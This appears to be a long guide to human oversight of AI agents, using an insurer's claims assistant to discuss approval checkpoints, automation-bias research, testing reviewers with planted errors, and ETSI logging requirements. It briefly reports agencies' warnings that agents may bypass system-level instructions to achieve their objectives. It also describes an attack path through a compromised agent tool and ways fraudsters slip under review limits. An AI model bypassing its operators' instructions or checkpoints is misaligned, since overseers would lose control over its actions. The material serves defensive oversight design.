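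Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has reached a similar conclusion in its framework for agents. According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, IMDA considers continuous review of all workflows impractical at scale and recommends human approval at checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for outlier behaviour. For the insurer, that could mean letting the agent read files and compare prices freely, but requiring approval before it pays someone, deletes a record or sends customer data outside the company.

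In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems, Computer Weekly reported. In a separate advisory on agents such as OpenClaw, the agency recommended human approval, trusted add-ons and the fewest permissions possible, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*.

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage in which the agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature.

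Read literally, the joint guidance would rule out an agent that pays repair shops, even if a person approves each payment. IMDA's checkpoints make sense only if agents sometimes prepare high-stakes actions. The stricter advice in the joint guidance is safer, but many operators will probably not follow it. The agencies observe that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, describes the recommended approach as progressive deployment starting with lower-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones could follow. A cautious operator could use the joint guidance to choose its agents' first tasks, and IMDA's checkpoints if it later expands them.

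The agent shouldn't be responsible for enforcing an operator's checkpoints. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, so a prompt instruction to ask before paying is weak protection. A payment system that rejects any order without a claims handler's approval is safer. It also covers sub-agents, which some agents create to handle part of a task and which may never have received the original instruction.

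The payment system should check for approval every time. In the agencies' support-desk scenario, an agent relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling tool can then reach account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. From there, the attacker can reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### When the system controls equipment

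In a factory or water plant, a wrong action can injure someone before anyone reads an alert. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may be too slow for these systems' strict timing. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

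The agencies distinguish between passive systems, which only make recommendations, and active ones, which influence control directly. A passive system is fairly easy to supervise because engineers can put its recommendations, such as replacing a bearing, through the change process they already use. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back in. If the connection is strictly one-way, an attacker who took over the AI couldn't use it to operate the equipment.

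Active systems are harder because problems can escalate before operators notice. For these systems, the agencies recommend adding points for human intervention based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the equipment. For example, engineers could let an AI adjust the pressure in a pipe freely between 3 and 5 bar, but have it hand control to an operator if an adjustment would take the pressure outside that range or if two gauges give different readings. The plant also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and staff who still know how to use either.

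### The case against approving every action

Mandatory approval can cost more than it saves. If a claims handler has to read every document to check the assistant's work, the insurer may be paying for both the assistant and the old process. Delay also harms the people waiting, such as a claimant who can't afford to repair a broken boiler until the insurer pays.

In some fast tasks, waiting for a person also leads to worse decisions. Suppose malware reaches one of the insurer's laptops at 3 a.m. Security software could disconnect the laptop within a second. If it has to wake an analyst first, the malware may reach the file servers before the analyst logs in. If the alarm were false, disconnecting the laptop would only delay one employee's work that morning. Even CISA's cautious guidance lists autonomous defence among the possible uses of AI on business networks.

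People can still control such a system by approving its rules and limits in advance. The insurer could let the software disconnect any staff laptop but no servers. The software could disconnect at most 20 laptops an hour, each for no more than four hours unless an analyst extends the block. Analysts can discuss these limits calmly during working hours. If the software reaches the hourly cap, it stops and alerts whoever is on duty. The pressure range in the pipe example works the same way.

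This reply is convincing for fast actions that someone can undo, but less so against an attacker who knows or guesses the limits. A fraudster who learns that the assistant pays invoices under €500 without approval can split a €5,000 invoice into eleven smaller ones. The insurer would also need a weekly limit on its total payments to each shop and someone to look into unusual patterns, though limits would still cover only the problems their designers anticipated.

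Limits also cannot replace human intervention where the law gives an individual a right to it. If the system refuses a customer's instalment request, for example, a cap on daily refusals does not help that customer.

Operators should label these limits accurately in their risk documents. For example, if the software enforces the cap on disconnected laptops but nobody receives the alert, the insurer shouldn't record the cap as human oversight, though it may still be a good security control.

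## Building and testing human review as a security control

If an operator lists human review as a risk control, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through that review. ETSI doesn't define any of the four verbs. The insurer's claims assistant, for example, cannot pay a repair shop's invoice until a claims handler releases the payment. Design would mean deciding which bad invoices the handler should catch and what they need to see to catch them. Development would cover the queue, the review screen and the block on unapproved payments. Verification would mean testing the review, and maintenance would mean repeating the tests whenever the model, the screen or the workload changes.

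To verify the review, the insurer has to test both the software and the handlers. The software is easier to test. The insurer can reject an invoice and check that it isn't paid, or approve one, change the bank details and check that the approval no longer counts. It also has to find out whether handlers recognise bad invoices. ETSI's guide recommends that organisations regularly measure the accuracy of reviewers' decisions. The guide isn't binding, but it is hard to see how else an operator could verify a control that consists of someone's judgement.

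### What reviewers need

In the same guide, ETSI warns that oversight can fail because the technical measures overburden reviewers or don't support them enough. *Human review*, a page from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a fuller list of what reviewers need. The ICO expects them to have the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge a decision, and to be able to influence senior managers. At the insurer, a handler whose bonus depends on how many claims they close probably isn't independent enough to be a reviewer.

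Reviewers also need access to the original material. The handler should be able to open the invoice, the photos of the damage and the assessor's notes from the review screen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may shape what a reviewer sees, so source data should be visible independently of the model's summary. Reviewers need it to catch ordinary mistakes too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who had an agent order food online. The participant read the agent's log and believed it, although it listed three items in the basket and the basket in the browser held two.

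Provision 5.1.1-1.1 requires AI security training to suit each employee's role. The handlers would benefit more from an afternoon reviewing 30 of the insurer's own invoices, ten of them bad, than from a general course on AI risks. The ICO also suggests standard checklists, which could include comparing the parts on the invoice with the damage in the photos.

The same regulator expects a manageable caseload. Time pressure's influence on automation bias may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology. But a handler can't compare an invoice with six photos in ten seconds, so the insurer should time the check before deciding how many invoices to give each handler.

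ETSI's guide says that a review screen should encourage rigorous assessment and not condition people to click an approve button. An operator can easily build the wrong kind of screen by accident, because busy handlers will approve if approving takes one click and rejecting requires filling in a form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

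This conflicts slightly with the ICO's advice to log every override with the reasons for it, since writing reasons takes extra effort. The insurer could ask handlers to choose a reason from a short menu for both approvals and rejections. A handler would pick "matches photos" to approve an invoice or "parts not damaged" to reject it, and either would take two clicks.

### How often people approve what they should reject

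Some of the best data on approval requests come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands on a developer's computer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

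Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where losing a folder would not have harmed them. Developers may take more care with their own code. But many developers want fewer requests, and 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

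The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early on.

In a second experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). People who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and mostly chose to have the system ask them each time. This group saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average, but let through about 60% of the excessive actions, nearly all by approving them when asked.

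Eighteen requests shouldn't exhaust anyone. These participants may not have realized that an action was outside the task, or may have thought it useful anyway. If so, asking them less often would not have helped.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found both problems in 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Sending fewer requests might persuade some users in the first group to turn approval back on, but the unclear requests need to show how the command would affect the files.

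*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, done well before AI agents, that found the same weakness in radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

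In 2022, Ben Green argued against policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, because people often can't do the job and the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments (cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

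The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Claims handlers who have checked invoices for ten years may therefore do far better than paid testers. But Dratsch's radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and the wrong suggestions still misled them. The insurer can't settle this from the literature, so it will have to test its own staff.

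### Whether explanations improve decisions

One common remedy is to show reviewers an explanation of the model's answer. Results on whether these explanations improve reviewers' decisions differ by task. How a system produces the explanations and whether they are true are separate questions.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 320 people in a pre-registered experiment. Participants judged whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations changed accuracy meaningfully, but people followed the model more often when they had an explanation, whether the model was right or wrong.

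Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar result with visual puzzles. They had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Participants' confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

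Verbal logic questions gave a different result. In a study of 80 people, Cohen and colleagues found that those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. The second group did better than the model, which got 60% right, but corrected only 47.5% of its errors.

Doctors may benefit too. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the gain may come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. When the researchers kept only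 the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, the explanations had no significant effect. That comparison also removed some of the cases where the format mattered most, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

The worst format in that experiment was the one that most resembled good medical practice, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists shown this list followed that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was sound. Those shown only a diagnosis followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases.

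The results are probably mixed because explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier research, finding that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. A reader can go through a logical argument line by line and find the bad step, but can test little in text about a visual pattern or a stranger's probable income.

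For the insurer, "the invoice is consistent with typical repair costs" is a poor explanation because the handler can only believe it or not. "The invoice includes a new bumper, but the bumper looks undamaged in photo 3" is much better because the handler can check the photo. That makes it useful even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its score.

### Changes to the screen that helped

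An approval request usually shows only the next step, even when the problem lies in earlier ones. For example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful person could easily approve the request.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four versions of the request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

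| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

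Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version added no facts but stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and let the reviewer open the log entries behind that statement. This seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted result was 7.9 points better than with the plain log, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these versions.

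These figures probably overstate how well all four versions would work in practice. Someone who rejects half the requests in a 20-minute session stays alert, while a claims handler might see one bad invoice a week. So the ranking of the versions is more useful to an operator than the percentages.

A better display can also make reviewers overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is very small, but the result is a good reason for operators to measure what reviewers catch with a new screen before relying on their opinions of it.

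Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. This takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the insurer could hide the assistant's recommendation only for invoices above €5,000.

People also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste, so the higher rate doesn't prove they would catch a dangerous one. But a person can at least form an opinion about a plan, which is often not possible with a single command.

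*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone, and letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that choice, a handler who refuses to pay a shop in cash might have to refuse again the next day. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an operator shouldn't treat 50 approvals in a row as permission to stop asking.

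### Reviewing everything or filtering first

All of these improvements take up reviewers' time, and the insurer has to decide where to spend it. Suppose its assistant takes 4,000 actions a day, of which 20 are wrong. An automated filter flags 200 actions as suspicious, including 16 of the wrong ones. Handlers spend three minutes on each flagged action and catch 70% of the errors they see. Alternatively, handlers could look at all 4,000 actions for 20 seconds each, about as long as Hossain's volunteers took on the two simpler requests. Assume they catch 40% of the errors at that speed, and that under either approach they wrongly stop 5% of the correct actions they review.

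| | Filter, then careful review | Hurried review of everything | Careful review of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Staff time per day | 10 hours | 22 hours | 200 hours |
| Wrong actions the handlers see | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong actions stopped | 11.2 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong actions that pass | 8.8 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct actions stopped by mistake | 9.2 | 199 | 199 |

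The filter lets the insurer stop more errors in less than half the time. Of the 8.8 errors that still get through, the filter misses 4 and the handlers miss 4.8. Hurried review also delays 199 correct actions a day, each of which could leave a claimant waiting for a repair.

Carefully reviewing every action stops the most errors, but it takes 190 more hours a day than reviewing only the actions the filter flags, and it stops only 2.8 more errors. That is about 68 hours of work for each extra error stopped, which makes sense only if the errors are very expensive. Loosening the filter would usually take less work per extra error. If it flagged 400 actions and caught 18 of the 20 errors, the handlers would need 20 hours and would stop 12.6 errors, which is about 7 more hours for each extra error than with the original filter.

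The advantage depends on the assumed catch rates. If handlers caught only half of the 16 flagged errors, they would stop 8, the same as with hurried review. If they did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about 2. Even if handlers catch 70% of flagged errors, the filter has to find at least 12 of the 20 errors for them to stop more than 8. The comparison also assumes that few of the 20 errors were designed to get past the filter. A fraudster who learns what the filter ignores can avoid human review, so the insurer should also send handlers a few unflagged actions chosen at random.

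In a filtered queue, the handlers' main contribution is to release the correct actions, though they also let some errors through. If the insurer blocked everything the filter flagged, it would stop 16 errors instead of 11.2, but it would also block 184 correct actions.

For a coding agent, blocking can work well, since the agent can often find another way to do the task. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

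An insurer that blocks invoices automatically still needs someone to handle complaints, because a repair shop can't look for another way to get paid. Some of the insurer's customers will also have a legal right to a human decision.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

The insurer can't learn its handlers' catch rate from ordinary records. A 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of invoices were bad and the handlers caught them all, or that 10% were bad and they missed most of them. Accuracy doesn't measure the catch rate either, because a handler who approves all 200 flagged actions without reading them is still right 184 times, or 92% of the time.

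The insurer therefore needs two separate numbers. The miss rate is the share of wrong actions that reviewers approve, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that they stop. In the example, these are 30% and 5%.

Measuring misses and false alarms separately also shows whether a change reduces one by increasing the other. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI models rather than people checked the work. When the models saw a detailed record of how the work was done, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the detailed record was worth having only if a miss did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The insurer can make the same calculation with its own costs, such as the average loss on a bad invoice and the cost of delaying a good one.

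The most direct way to measure misses is to plant known errors in the queue. The insurer could take an old invoice, add a part that the car didn't need, and see whether the handler notices. The planted invoice must never lead to a payment. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so nothing dangerous could run if they approved. The insurer could mark its planted invoices in the payment system to block payment whatever the handler decided.

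Measuring the catch rate reliably takes time. If handlers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. At two planted errors a day, 50 would take five working weeks. The insurer can test faster before launch by giving handlers a practice queue with far more errors than usual. They will probably do better there than in real work, because people who expect errors look for them, so the result is best treated as an upper limit.

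Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every fake invoice has an implausibly high total, the test will show only that handlers can spot high totals. The insurer could base the planted errors on past fraud cases, threats in its threat model and mistakes the assistant made during testing. It should include some that handlers can catch only by opening the photos, to test whether they open them.

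The second method is sampled re-review, in which another employee checks a random selection of finished decisions. ETSI's guide gives the example of a company that regularly samples candidates its hiring chatbot flagged as unsuitable, and assesses whether staff were right to confirm or override the chatbot. The second reviewer should not see the first decision until they have made their own, or they may just agree with it. Re-review is well suited to finding false alarms, since a sample of rejected invoices will show how many were fine.

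Re-review is slow at finding rare errors. In the example, 4 of the 3,800 unflagged actions are wrong, so even a perfect checker who reviewed 100 unflagged actions a day would find only about one error every ten days. Planted errors can test the filter much faster. The insurer can send 100 planted errors through the filter in an afternoon and count how many it flags, without using the handlers' time.

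Neither method shows whether the assistant caused a mistake or the handler would have made it anyway. To find out, the insurer can have handlers judge some invoices on their own, then show them the assistant's recommendation and let them change their minds. It can then count how often a handler switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one, which *Stuck on Suggestions* describes as the more precise way to measure automation bias. If this happens often, the insurer should hide the recommendation until the handler has decided. If handlers were mostly wrong from the start, they need training or better photos.

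The ICO suggests a related exercise it calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. For example, the screen might show that the assistant is 98% certain the invoice is valid, but a handler who has seen the undamaged bumper should still reject it.

Staff will resent these tests if they feel like a trap. The insurer should tell handlers that it plants errors, without saying which invoices contain them, and show them afterwards what they missed. ETSI's guide recommends assessing how well the system supports people's understanding, as well as how each individual performs. A handler who misses an extra bumper may need help, but if 14 out of 20 handlers miss it, the photo is probably too small.

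Before testing, the operator should write down the result it needs, based on its risk assessment. The ICO expects a test plan to include the sampling method and size, a target accuracy rate and acceptable tolerances. If the insurer accepted the risk of paying invoices through the assistant because it expected handlers to stop 70% of the flagged errors, the target is 70%, and a result of 45% means the risk is larger than the insurer accepted.

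The insurer then has to change something and test again. It could give handlers more time, improve the screen or lower the limit on the value of invoices the assistant may prepare. The ICO also advises having a fallback, such as a return to manual processing, for when reviewers find a problem that calls the whole system into question. For the insurer, that would mean keeping a few people who can process invoices without the assistant.

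## Documenting the system and recording what it did

Suppose a repair shop complains in June that the insurer wrongly held up its invoice in January. The insurer has updated the model since then, and the handler who checked the invoice has left. The insurer can explain what happened only if it kept records at the time.

*Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (ETSI TS 104 224, 2025) compares explicability to the instruction "show your working". To explain an AI system, an organisation first documents what the system is for and which data it uses, and the running system then collects evidence of what it does. The specification covers techniques for analysing the model itself in one short clause, as a complement to the documents and evidence.

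EN 304 223 does not cite TS 104 224, so an organisation can conform to either without the other. An assessor checking a system against EN 304 223 has no grounds to demand the documents in TS 104 224. Only ETSI's implementation guide connects the two, matching TS 104 224 to three of the standard's principles, most closely Principle 8 on documenting data, models and prompts. The TS 104 224 documents are still worth having because they cover much of what Developers have to write down anyway.

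### Static explicability

Static explicability is documentation that lets a lay person understand a system's purpose, its data and who is responsible for it. ETSI's example is a garden camera that recognises cats, dogs, foxes and badgers at night. A lay person can understand what the camera is for and that it learned from labelled pictures, and can test it by walking a dog past it.

ETSI lists five elements and requires four of them. It "strongly" recommends the fifth, the method for checking data quality. All five were only recommendations in ETSI's *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023), the report that the specification replaced.

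The statement of purpose has to be unambiguous, complete, precise and well structured. "Complete" means the reader needs no other document to understand it. "The system uses AI to combat fraud" would fail, because it could describe software that flags invoices or software that rejects them.

The template in the specification's Annex D has one row for each element. Suppose the insurer takes an openly available classification model, which sorts cases into categories, and trains it further to detect fraudulent repair invoices. Its entries might look like this:

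| Element | Status | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement of system purpose | Mandatory | The system helps claims handlers find repair invoices that may be fraudulent. An AI model compares each invoice with past invoices and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Invoices that score 80 or more go to a handler, who decides whether to pay. The system cannot reject an invoice. |
| 2a. Identification of data sources | Mandatory | 60,000 invoices from our claims archive, 2021 to 2025, which we check against the archive's own index. A monthly list of part prices from an outside supplier, which signs each file digitally. |
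| 2b. Purpose of data sources | Mandatory | The invoices train and test the model. The price list shows how far each charge is from the usual price. |
| 2c. Methods used to determine data quality | Strongly recommended | Each year, two investigators re-check 500 random invoices. Past investigations concentrated on small repair shops, so we also compare how often the model wrongly flags small and large shops. |
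| 3. Identity of liable party | Mandatory | Head of analytics: the model and the score limit. Archive manager: the invoices. Price supplier: errors in the price list. Head of claims: payment decisions. |

The optional row may be the most useful one here. If investigators mostly looked at small shops, they mostly found fraud there, and the model may have learned to associate small shops in general with fraud. The insurer could leave this row blank and still conform. ETSI also recommends documenting why the designer chose one data source over similar ones and how the designer compensated for any bias.

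The liable party is whoever has to maintain a particular part of the system or correct errors in it. Naming a person for each part saves time when something goes wrong. If the price list contains a mistake, the handler who notices it knows to contact the supplier rather than the analytics team.

The documents also have to describe the current system, so the insurer has to update the table if it adds a component that compares invoices with photos of the damage.

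### Run-time explicability

Run-time explicability is evidence of what contributed to a particular action, collected while the system runs. It is collected partly so that nobody can later dispute whether an AI component took part. This evidence builds on the static documents, since a log entry such as "price list, September" means little to someone who doesn't know what the price list is for.

ETSI does not expect a full record of every decision, because a system can decide so quickly that creating and securely storing detailed evidence each time would overload it. This is a concern for a card network that checks thousands of payments a second. If the insurer scores 400 invoices a day and each record takes up 5 kilobytes, it needs only 2 megabytes of storage a day and can easily record every decision.

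Recording only some decisions can also cause legal problems. If the credit-scoring system refuses a customer, that customer may have a right to an explanation of that refusal, so the insurer needs a record of every refusal.

The specification requires the system's documentation to identify the events an organisation must log, which leaves the choice to whoever writes it. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from May 2026 for the AI Act's logging requirement, gives examples of events, including changes in a system's inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality. An event can also be an expected change that doesn't happen. For the insurer, that could be a flagged invoice that no handler opens within two days.

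Each log record has to be sufficient to identify what triggered the event. ETSI also recommends four kinds of detail and a clearly identified liable party. A record for one flagged invoice might read:

| Content | Force | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger conditions | Shall | Invoice 48213 scored 87, and the limit is 80. Sent to a handler. |
| Time, and the clock it is based on | Should | 14 October 2026, 09:42:17 UTC |
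| Software versions | Should | Fraud model 3.2, invoice reader 1.8 |
| Hardware involved | Should | Scoring server B |
| Data and its supply chain | Should | Invoice file as received from the repair shop. Price list for September 2026, from the outside supplier. |
| Liable party | Should | Head of analytics |

The clock matters when an investigator combines logs from several systems. If the payment system's clock is three minutes slow, a payment can seem to come before its approval. If someone tampers with server B, the insurer can use the hardware entry to find the invoices that this server scored.

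The data entry is useful only if the insurer can show that nobody has altered the data since. ETSI requires organisations to assure the integrity of data in storage and in transit, and suggests using cryptographic hashes to do this. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If the insurer stores the hash of invoice 48213 in the log, it can later prove that the invoice in its archive is the one the model scored.

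### Audit trails and logs in EN 304 223

EN 304 223 spreads similar duties over several provisions, most of them for Developers.

| Provision | Who | Force | What they have to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Developers | Shall | An audit trail for the AI system, including the operation and life cycle of its models, datasets and prompts |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Shall | An audit trail of the system's design and of the plans for maintaining it after deployment |
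| 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Should | A log of changes to system prompts and other configuration |
| 5.4.2-1 | System Operators | Shall | A log of system and user actions |

The insurer trained the fraud model further, so it is a Developer and all four provisions apply. Only the last applies to an operator that installs a finished system unchanged. Under ETSI's standard, that operator's vendor should share the design documentation and "can" share the log of prompt changes, so an operator that wants either should ask for it in the contract. Provision 5.2.3-2 gives operators a reason to ask, because it requires those that choose a poorly documented model to be able to justify that choice in writing.

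A system prompt is the set of instructions that a language model receives before each task. Suppose someone at the insurer shortens the claims assistant's prompt and deletes the instruction to compare each invoice with the damage assessor's estimate. The assistant may then start preparing payments for inflated invoices, even though the model and the software have not changed. Without a log of prompt changes, the insurer could spend weeks looking for the cause.

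Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends logging prompt changes, but 5.1.2-3 already requires an audit trail that includes the life cycle of prompts. A Developer with no record of its prompt changes would struggle to show that it meets 5.1.2-3. Keeping one takes little effort. ETSI's guide suggests recording the date, the user and a description of each change, and alerting administrators when someone edits a prompt that contains safety rules. For critical systems with compliance requirements, it recommends storage that nobody can overwrite.

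Logging also conflicts with privacy. For a chatbot, the guide advises organisations to log details such as times and session numbers, but to avoid storing full prompts and answers unless they are anonymised or necessary for troubleshooting. With a log like that, the insurer could show that its assistant drafted a letter at 14:05 but not what the letter said. One solution is to leave each letter in the claims file, where the insurer has to keep it anyway, and put only a reference and a hash in the log. Investigators can then find the letter, but someone who obtains only the log can't read the letter.

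How long to keep logs depends on how late a problem can surface. The guide's example company keeps chatbot logs for a year, and the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for deployers of high-risk systems. Under CEN's draft, if the possible harm is irreversible, providers have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and its cause. The insurer's fraud investigators may take two years to discover a dishonest repair shop, so keeping the fraud model's logs for six months would not be enough.

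### Publishing how accurate the system is

ETSI requires the designer to define and publish the system's expected accuracy. The documentation has to name the measure and the level that the system should reach. ETSI recommends two measures, precision and recall:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the system's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant cases that it finds. In ETSI's example, a system looks for dogs in an image of twelve dogs and ten cats. It identifies eight animals as dogs, but three of them are cats, so its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. It finds five of the twelve dogs, so its recall is 5/12, or about 42%.

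An operator needs both figures because either one can be high even when the system performs badly. A system that labelled every animal a dog would have a recall of 100%, and one that labelled only the single most obvious dog would probably have a precision of 100%. Which figure matters more depends on the use. ETSI also describes a face recognition system that admitted 100 people to a secure building. Two of them should not have got in, so its precision was 98%. It also turned away 22 of the 120 people who should have got in, so its recall was 82%. For a secure building, admitting the two intruders is probably a bigger problem than turning away the 22 people.

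The filter in the previous section flagged 200 of the assistant's actions, 16 of which were wrong, and missed 4 other wrong actions. Its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%. The low precision is acceptable because a false alarm takes a handler three minutes, while a missed error can cost thousands of euros.

Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If the assistant made 40 errors a day instead of 20, and the same filter still caught 80% of them with about as many false alarms, its precision would rise to about 15%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also states how many bad cases were in the test data.

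ETSI recommends measuring precision and recall on live data as well as on a fixed test set, but notes that these measures are reliable only when someone already knows the right answers. In live use, the insurer can estimate the fraud model's recall with planted invoices and random re-checks, the same way it estimates its handlers' catch rate.

These measures suit a classifier because each of its answers is right or wrong, but a text generator's answers are harder to count that way. If the drafting assistant writes a letter with the correct payout, a wrong deadline and a slightly rude closing line, it is unclear whether the letter is a true positive or a false positive. Two good letters about the same claim may also share hardly any sentences.

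The insurer could split each letter into factual statements and check them against the claims file. If nine out of ten statements are correct, the letter's precision is 90%. If the letter should have covered six points and covers five, its recall is 83%. But people may disagree about what counts as one statement. A wrong payout also lowers precision only as much as a misspelt street name, so the insurer would have to report serious errors separately.

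ETSI's guide likewise suggests tracking prediction accuracy for a fraud model, but for large language models it recommends periodic fact-checking and automated comparisons of the output's meaning with trusted texts. These comparisons need care because "we will pay your claim" and "we will not pay your claim" differ by only one word and may score as similar. When a language model sorts items, such as sending claims to the right team, precision and recall can be used as usual.

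### What a record leaves unexplained

The record for invoice 48213 shows what went into the model, what came out and who has to deal with any problem. Suppose the price supplier admits in November that its September list left out parts for hybrid cars. The insurer can search its log for every invoice that the model scored with that list and have handlers check them again. It can do this without understanding the model, which is a strong argument for starting with records. Records are also fairly cheap and work for any kind of model.

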